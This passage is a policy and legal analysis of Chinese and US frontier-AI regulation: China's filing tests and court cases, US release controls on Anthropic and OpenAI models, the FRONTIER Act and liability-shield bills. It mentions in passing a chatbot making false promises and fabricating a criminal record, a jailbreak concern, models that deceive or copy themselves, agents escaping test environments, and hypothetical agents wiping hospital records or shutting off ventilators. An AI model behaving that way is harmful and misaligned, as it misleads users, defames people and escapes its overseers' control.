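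By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 had registered, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. A live service must prominently display its model's name and number so users can look for them.

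A filing (*bei'an*) formally only notifies the authorities, but in practice it works much like a license, because the company has to wait for officials to accept it and they can keep asking for changes. The Interim Measures do not describe this procedure. Article 17 refers only to a security assessment and to an older filing for algorithms, which *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces to 2022 rules on recommendation systems. Regulators developed the separate filing for models afterwards.

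### What the tests measure

The best-known version of the tests is in TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard with broadly similar requirements took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
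| People check the training data | 4,000 items | At least 98 in 100 free of problems when software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 96 in 100 when people check |
| The model answers test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

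Without the last test, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse any question that sounded sensitive. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside body. Because it knows the pass marks, it can tune the model to meet them, although officials also ask questions of their own, which makes this harder. The 90% mark is also fairly low, since a chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to one test question in ten and still pass. What the company does after release therefore matters a great deal.

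### Political censorship and protection from harm

TC260's document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, support for separatism and damage to the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights to health, reputation and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

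These rules protect both the government from criticism, by banning content that harms the national image, and individuals, by banning invented criminal records about them. The CAC enforces both bans through the same filing. The company is expected to prevent the homework chatbot from answering a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and from making up a criminal record for a user's classmate.

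The tests focus most on discrimination and on the first group, which includes the political content. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in these two groups, but only 20 on each of the others. The keyword list and the refusal test need to cover only these two groups. A company could therefore meet those two requirements without blocking any requests for dangerous medical advice.

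The official explanation of the Interim Measures, *Questions and Answers on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, cites false information, privacy, data security and bias as reasons for the rules. These are real problems, and some of the duties protect ordinary users, but it is hard to judge how much because official figures for removed content usually combine political material with fraud and pornography.

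### Duties after release

Article 9 makes the provider (the company offering the service) responsible as a producer of online content, which is a heavier responsibility than a website has for hosting what others write. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report it to the authorities. The provider must also run a complaints system and act against users who break the law.

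A draft from April 2023 would have required all output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final text requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable.

Labeling rules have applied since September 1, 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video generally need a noticeable label, and the file must carry hidden data identifying the provider. Social networks must look for that data and warn users about confirmed or suspected AI content. People who post such content must declare it. The labels help honest users, but a fraudster can remove an image's hidden data by taking a screenshot. In February 2026, regulators launched a crackdown on false content without AI labels, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for February (2026).

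Separate rules on chatbots that imitate a human companion took effect in July 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026), the rules make providers responsible for safety from launch to shutdown and bar them from giving users' conversations to third parties. That ban would have been directly at issue in a sale like Character.AI's.

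The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services Formally Introduced* (2023) explains that the drafters removed the fines, preferring that officials first order corrections, then suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. Officials can also impose penalties under other laws. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to stop illegal content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), though a suspension would cost a large developer far more.

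Regulators use these powers. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million items, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for July (2026). Those 14,000 products are more than six times the number that have ever filed or registered. Either many products launch without filing, or the count includes many small tools that did not need to file.

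### How the courts divide responsibility

Victims have to sue for compensation under the Civil Code or copyright law, because filing does not provide any. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Chinese company held the rights to the character in China, and users of an AI website could get pictures of him by asking. The court held that the website's operator had infringed copyright, ordered it to block such pictures and awarded the company 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

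The court awarded damages because the website had failed to take reasonable care. The website had no proper complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its images clearly. The court took these duties largely from the Interim Measures, so breaking the safety rules helped prove fault. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the website used another company's model and had not trained it.

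In 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a man named Liang, who had sued a chatbot's developer (AlphaBits, 2026, *AI Governance Issues*). He had used the chatbot to look up a university for a relative, and it gave him wrong information. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be mistaken. The promise did not bind the company, because a chatbot cannot make legal commitments on its own.

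The Hangzhou court treated the chatbot as a service and applied ordinary fault liability, not the strict liability that applies to defective products. According to a Workers' Daily article that CFi.CN republished as *Who Is Liable When "AI Hallucinations" Make Things Up?* (2026), the court reasoned that the developer had to screen strictly for illegal content, but that no law required it to guarantee the accuracy of everything else, which existing technology could not do. The developer had also warned users that answers could be wrong.

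The same article describes a case with the opposite result. A man surnamed Li searched for his name, and the platform's AI answer falsely said he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, with his photograph displayed beside the claim. He complained by email without success. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held the platform liable and ordered a written apology, reasoning that a company that compiles and publishes an answer itself has a higher duty to check it.

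Differences in the facts help reconcile the two decisions. Liang received a wrong answer in a private conversation and could have checked it with the university, while Li faced a false accusation that anyone searching for him might see. The Nanjing platform had also received a complaint. None of the three courts treated filing as a defense in itself, and all of them examined what the company had done.

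In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first national guidance on AI disputes. Under the guidance, liability requires fault unless another law provides otherwise, according to People's Court Daily's *People First, AI for Good* (2026). A provider whose AI output violates someone's right to reputation or privacy becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. Zhou Jiahai, a senior official at the court, argues in CCTV News' *Who Is Responsible When AI-Generated Content Infringes Rights?* (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every answer in advance.

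The notice rule works well when a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation, but it does little for someone harmed by the chatbot's first answer, because the harm happens before she complains. She would have to prove that the company was careless in some other way, or persuade a court that the chatbot was a defective product.

Victims of deepfakes have a faster remedy. For example, if a woman whose face appears in fabricated sexual content can show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order both the user and the AI provider to act (Liu, 2026, *Supreme People's Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI*). In copyright cases, the guidance also requires a developer that denies infringement to explain its training data and how its model works. This makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, as the EU's disclosure rules also aim to do.

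### The case for the Chinese approach and the case against it

The Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch, and officials can enforce them without waiting for a victim to sue. Official enforcement matters because court awards are tiny. The prospect of having its chatbot suspended gives a large developer a reason to spend more on safety, while a 10,000 yuan award or an apology gives it almost none. Filing has also become faster. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that it took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

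The main objection is that outsiders cannot see how officials decide. The CAC publishes a list of the services it accepts but not the applications it rejects or its reasons, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate or check whether similar companies get similar treatment. A company that needs officials to accept its next release is unlikely to challenge them in court. The broad categories of forbidden content make the problem worse, because a developer that cannot tell what is forbidden will tend to censor too much.

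There is better evidence that the filing requirement can be enforced than that it makes chatbots safer. Companies have completed more than a thousand filings, which shows that they take the requirement seriously, but the government has published nothing that would show whether filed chatbots injure fewer people than unfiled ones would.

### Catastrophic risk and the promised AI law

Little of this system was designed to prevent a catastrophe. TC260's document advises companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. The filing process mainly tests a model's answers to questions, so an agent that can break into other computers might pass every test in the table. Because research is exempt, the system also doesn't cover accidents before release, whereas California at least requires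 large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

Open-weight models are another gap. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over the past year, slightly more than American ones, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Filing covers services for the public in China, so it does not cover what someone abroad does with a downloaded model. The Supreme People's Court's guidance also lets courts excuse people who share code modules openly and free of charge, if they have disclosed what the code does and its safety risks. CCTV News' *AI Disputes Now Have a Yardstick* (2026) quotes Shen Weixing, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, who defends this because people who share code cannot control how it is later used. The exemption is fair to a volunteer programmer, but it leaves open who should pay if an altered model causes a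 disaster.

The amended Cybersecurity Law moved slightly toward broader safety rules. It commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks and strengthening safety supervision, but it does not specify which dangerous abilities frontier developers should test for.

In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law, as IT Home's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (2026) reports. The agency repeated the promise on November 3. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, said that China would set safety standards for every stage of AI systems, from development to use. The plan includes transition periods for companies and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test new products under supervision and looser rules.

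The timing is uncertain, since China's cabinet put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. Caixin's *China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the country still has no dedicated national AI statute. The most important part of the November plan may be its call for developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the law makes this disclosure compulsory and covers models still in testing, Chinese regulators would learn about accidents that the filing system misses.

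## The US federal government: release controls and the FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal law written for frontier AI, but in 2026 the executive branch began to decide when some of the most capable models could reach the public. It used an executive order that asks developers to cooperate and export controls that can force them to. Members of Congress have since proposed giving such powers a clearer legal basis. Their most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal audits and incident reports but leave compensation for victims almost entirely to state law.

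### The June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities. In May, President Trump postponed signing an order on such models because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on June 2, he signed a similar order, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

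The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners could include companies that run power grids or banks, which would get time to fix their software before criminals could use the model against it.

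Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Because the tests measure hacking ability, a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens but little skill at breaking into computers might not qualify.

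### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These controls normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, and they can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals everywhere. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

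The government cited national security. In a statement that day, Anthropic objected that officials had acted on a "narrow potential jailbreak", a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department.

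OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that they were still withholding it.

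### Is this licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress makes this claim in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 delay that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

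The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that officials now set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" request.

The administration denies that it is doing this. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports a social media post in which the White House said it was not conducting AI model oversight, and the administration can also point to section 3(c) of the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepts that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", but observes that the order sets up the government test for dangerous abilities that a mandatory system would need.

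The denial is narrowly right, because no law barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 without asking. But the export controls on Anthropic were legally binding, and Lutnick himself used the word "approve". "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for models that worry the government, though perhaps not for every frontier release.

China's filing system is similar, but its pass marks and list of accepted services are public. The American test is classified and the framework is secret, so a company cannot easily tell what it must do, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The Center for American Progress fears political favoritism, particularly because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The informal approach is faster than legislation,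 since officials dealt with a new danger within weeks while Congress was still drafting bills.

These controls give people injured by a model no new legal remedy, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable right against the government or anyone else. If officials clear a model and an agent running on it later wipes a hospital's records, the hospital has to sue under the same state laws as before. The developer might cite the clearance as evidence of reasonable care, but it would struggle to show a jury what a classified test had measured.

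### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress had already argued for a year about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many senators objected that the moratorium offered no federal protection in return.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft paired federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's wide range of topics, from AI literacy to international standards. Industry, civil society and labor groups all found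 reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors then spent seven weeks reworking the sections on the Commerce Department and narrowed the preemption of state law. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with four cosponsors, two from each party. The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of most of its rules.

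The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers. Companies in higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
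| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A startup with $400 million in revenue would be too small for the Illinois audit but would need a federal one if it had spent $1 billion on AI. However, a research laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier because of the revenue test.

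The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If models below the thresholds became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below its threshold.

### The yearly audit

The audit for large developers closely follows the one in Illinois, which a developer can pass with a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act would make that harder by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The effect would depend on how strict those requirements are. The bill lists the topics they must cover, such as how a developer identifies dangerous abilities, but not how much testing is enough, so an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could require little more than a description of each topic.

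### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary, though the government would not license the models themselves. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including those for its own staff's use of unreleased models. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. If a new ability made an earlier favorable finding wrong, the verifier would have to report this within a week.

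The government could also demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, which Illinois officials cannot do. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The system depends on verifiers that may not yet exist. The duty would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. Few people outside the main laboratories have the necessary skills, and many who do have worked for the companies they would assess. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent enough.

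### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier would apply an unusual test. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In rough terms, a model passes if

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm it would cause.

This kind of test allows a valuable model to pose some risk, just as medicines are allowed to. A zero-risk rule would probably prohibit every frontier model.

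But the test can excuse a developer that skips precautions worth their cost. In the earlier example, $50 million of care would have prevented $80 million in expected harm. If the model's expected benefits were $1 billion, it would pass without that care, because the benefits would far outweigh the $100 million in expected harm. A negligence court would instead ask whether the care was worth its cost, which it was.

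The bill also does not specify whose benefits count, though customers and shareholders may receive most of the gains from a model while other people bear the risk. Verifiers would have to weigh the value of future medical discoveries, for example, against a small chance of an epidemic. They have little data on either, and an optimistic forecast of the benefits could justify almost any model.

An unfavorable assessment would not automatically block a model's release. The bill penalizes a developer that refuses access to its verifier or fails to respond to a report. It sets no separate penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, though regulations could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report, and customers might react to it. The government would normally need an emergency order to stop the release.

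### Incident reports and emergency orders

All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would count loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt. It would also count unauthorized access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. The bill does not define "loss of control", so companies could dispute whether an agent that briefly left its test environment qualified.

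Emergency orders have a much higher threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if the model presented an imminent risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

The process would start with a provisional order lasting no more than 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days after that to decide. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

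No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore have a model blocked for 45 days without court review, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable in June. But the developer would learn what the danger was and what would end the order. The Secretary would have to inform Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. Part of Anthropic's complaint in June was that no such process existed.

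Section 8 would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent only some improvised controls. Officials could avoid the limit by giving another reason for restricting a model, such as keeping ordinary hacking tools from foreigners. A company that quietly agreed to a request, as OpenAI did, would be unlikely to challenge it.

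Anyone who broke an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violator could go to prison for up to 10 years. For most other violations, the maximum is $1 million a day. If a court treated a skipped safety test as a continuing violation, the maximum penalty would reach $50 million after 50 days, equal to the cost of the extra care in the worked example.

### What victims could claim

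The FRONTIER Act would give people no new right to sue a developer. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted into the system could sue for penalties, but the bill sets no money aside for victims. Congress is considering liability in separate bills, including the CLAIM Act and the AI LEAD Act.

The bill does not make compliance a defense, either. A developer with a favorable assessment could still lose a negligence case, and an unfavorable assessment might help the plaintiff. The public could not obtain the government's copy of an assessment through a freedom of information request, but a court could order the developer to hand over its own copy.

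Verifiers would get far more protection. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. A city that lost its power grid, for example, could not recover damages from the verifier, even if the assessment had been careless.

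The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, with no legal or factual justification, in disregard of a great and obvious risk. But the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the 2005 law's fund for people seriously injured by those products.

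There is a reasonable case for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause $10 billion in damage. Few firms would accept that exposure, and one that did could not pay the damages. If fear of lawsuits kept every firm out of the market, the largest developers would have no verifier.

Complete immunity for careless work is harder to defend. It leaves the risk of losing a license as the main reason to be thorough, and the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke one if there are only two or three verifiers. Congress could instead have capped damages at, say, ten times the verifier's fee, or required insurance. Oddly, the immunity also covers only catastrophes. In theory, a careless verifier would have more to fear from a lawsuit over a $20 million accident than over a $2 billion one, although in either case a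 victim would first have to show that the verifier owed them a duty of care.

### Which state laws would remain

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: publishing safety information, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws fall within these areas. The bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, so a state would have a weak argument that the word "new" spares laws already in force.

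This ban would never expire, unlike the one in the June draft. It has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, so California might have to stop enforcing its rules months before any federal official could enforce a substitute. The bill also does not specify what happens to the ban if a court strikes down the federal disclosure duties, for example on free speech grounds.

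States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI, decide how their own agencies use it, and enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. California's rules on companion chatbots would probably survive, since they don't concern catastrophic risk and the bill specifically protects laws about harm to children.

A state could apparently even revive the part of SB 1047 that would have let it seek damages after a catastrophe, because compensation is not one of the three preempted areas. But the state could not require an audit of whether a developer was being careful, so the law would take effect only after harm had occurred.

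### Would a negligence verdict for poor testing survive?

Suppose a coding agent wipes a Chicago hospital's records, and a jury finds the agent's developer negligent for not testing whether the agent would attack other computers. On appeal, the developer argues that the FRONTIER Act preempts the verdict because Illinois is in effect telling it how to test a frontier model.

It would have some precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence claims against the maker of a device that regulators had approved. The Court reasoned that a verdict also imposes a requirement, because a company has to change its conduct to avoid another one. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirement".

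The verdict should survive, because the hospital would have two good arguments against preemption. First, the preempted areas cover what a developer discloses, how outsiders check it and what it reports to officials, not how it tests a model internally. Second, negligence is a generally applicable rule, and the bill expressly preserves such rules.

Other claims would be less secure. If the hospital argued that the developer should have published its test results, warned of a catastrophic danger or hired an outside evaluator, a verdict in its favor would come close to a state disclosure rule. Plaintiffs' lawyers would be wise to build their cases around careless design and testing, and use missing warnings only as supporting evidence.

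A very large developer could also argue that the verdict conflicts with the purpose of the federal system. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. The Court did so even though the statute preserved common-law claims. A developer could similarly say that Congress wanted verifiers, not juries, to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

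That argument looks weaker here, because the bill tests whether a model is worth its risk overall and does not give developers a right to omit sensible precautions. The argument would be stronger if the Under Secretary wrote detailed testing rules that left companies a choice of methods. Congress could remove most of the doubt with one sentence stating that neither the act nor compliance with it displaces claims for damages under state law.

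### The other proposals and the new Congress

Senate leaders have been negotiating a bill that would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which has no general duty of care and allows emergency orders only when a catastrophe is imminent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

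The Senate bill would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the bill's value to victims would depend on its wording. A duty of care that only the government could enforce would give injured people no direct remedy. If the bill also displaced state negligence law, victims would be worse off than they are now. If it left that law in place, they might use a breach of the federal duty as evidence that a developer had been careless.

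The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might schedule another.

Anthropic has asked for a power like the one in the Senate draft. On June 10, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's accompanying proposal would tie fines to global revenue, as the EU does. For the largest developers, such fines could far exceed those in the FRONTIER Act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*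 (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, since strict rules burden new competitors most. Two days after the essay, the government took Anthropic's models off the market. The company replied that it still supported a power to block releases, provided the process was fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take control in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. The FRONTIER Act had not left committee by September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. The Senate negotiators will need a new agreement under a different majority. Anthropic's proposal will have no legal effect unless a member of Congress takes it up.

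Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Senator Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him, so her framework for AI legislation matters more than it did in the summer.

The change of majority may matter most for preemption. House plans from November would keep stronger state laws in force, so federal law would set a minimum rather than replace them. Illinois could then keep its audit while Congress extended basic duties to the whole country. Developers would still face different state rules, which many of them wanted Congress to end, so they would have less reason to support such a federal law. Trump can also veto any bill, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

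## Bills that would shield developers from liability or extend it

If a frontier model caused a disaster in the United States, the victims would rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law, which courts have barely begun to apply to AI. Legislators have proposed some bills that would extend developers' liability and others that would shield them from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick that deters harm and immunity a carrot that can persuade companies to accept audits and disclose more.

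The Trump administration has at different times favored shielding developers from liability and extending it. Its legislative framework of March 2026 opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum (2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

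### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report with the model. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a qualifying developer that was merely careless would not be liable.

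A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The threshold can have the strange effect of protecting a developer from negligence suits because more people died. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed a danger, and its agent then shut down ventilators in several hospitals on its own initiative. The patients' families could sue for negligence if 90 patients died and nobody else was hurt, but not if 110 died.

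The shield would also remove the developer's financial reason to take care. Even the rich developer in the earlier example would no longer gain by spending $50 million on precautions. It would expect to pay no damages with or without them, unless a court was likely to call their absence reckless.

The bill requires little of developers in exchange for immunity. The protocol only has to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards at a high level, and no outsider has to check it. A developer that broke its promises about monitoring after release would apparently keep its immunity. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

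A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The second option would at least let outside experts test the models, but the developer would qualify even if the agency had no power to delay a release.

PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His description of the question did not mention the conditions attached to the exemption, so the poll is weak evidence of how people view this bill.

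The largest developers could pay for a $1 billion accident and perhaps a $10 billion one, so SB 3444 would remove liability where it can still deter carelessness. A defender of the bill could fairly say that it gives up little in the case of a $1 trillion loss, which no company could pay for.

In April, while SB 3444 was still in committee, Cunningham himself called it "highly unlikely" that the final version would contain sweeping relief for developers. The Washington Examiner reported that legislators passed SB 315, the audit law, in May. That law gives developers no immunity.

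### Ball's private auditors and California's SB 813

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. These bodies would need technical expertise and independence from the industry. Developers could choose to join one, which would then audit them every year. Those that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

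The developer would lose its protection if it acted with recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or if it failed to keep to the standards. It would also remain liable for harm that did not involve a customer's misuse, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing. Ball suggests that the shield could weaken or disappear above a limit such as $500 million in damage, whereas SB 3444 gives immunity only above a high threshold.

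Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate the victims of fraudulent callers. The comparison is fair for an ordinary scam that the criminal could have carried out without AI. It is less convincing when the model supplies dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, because a telephone does not supply such knowledge to its user.

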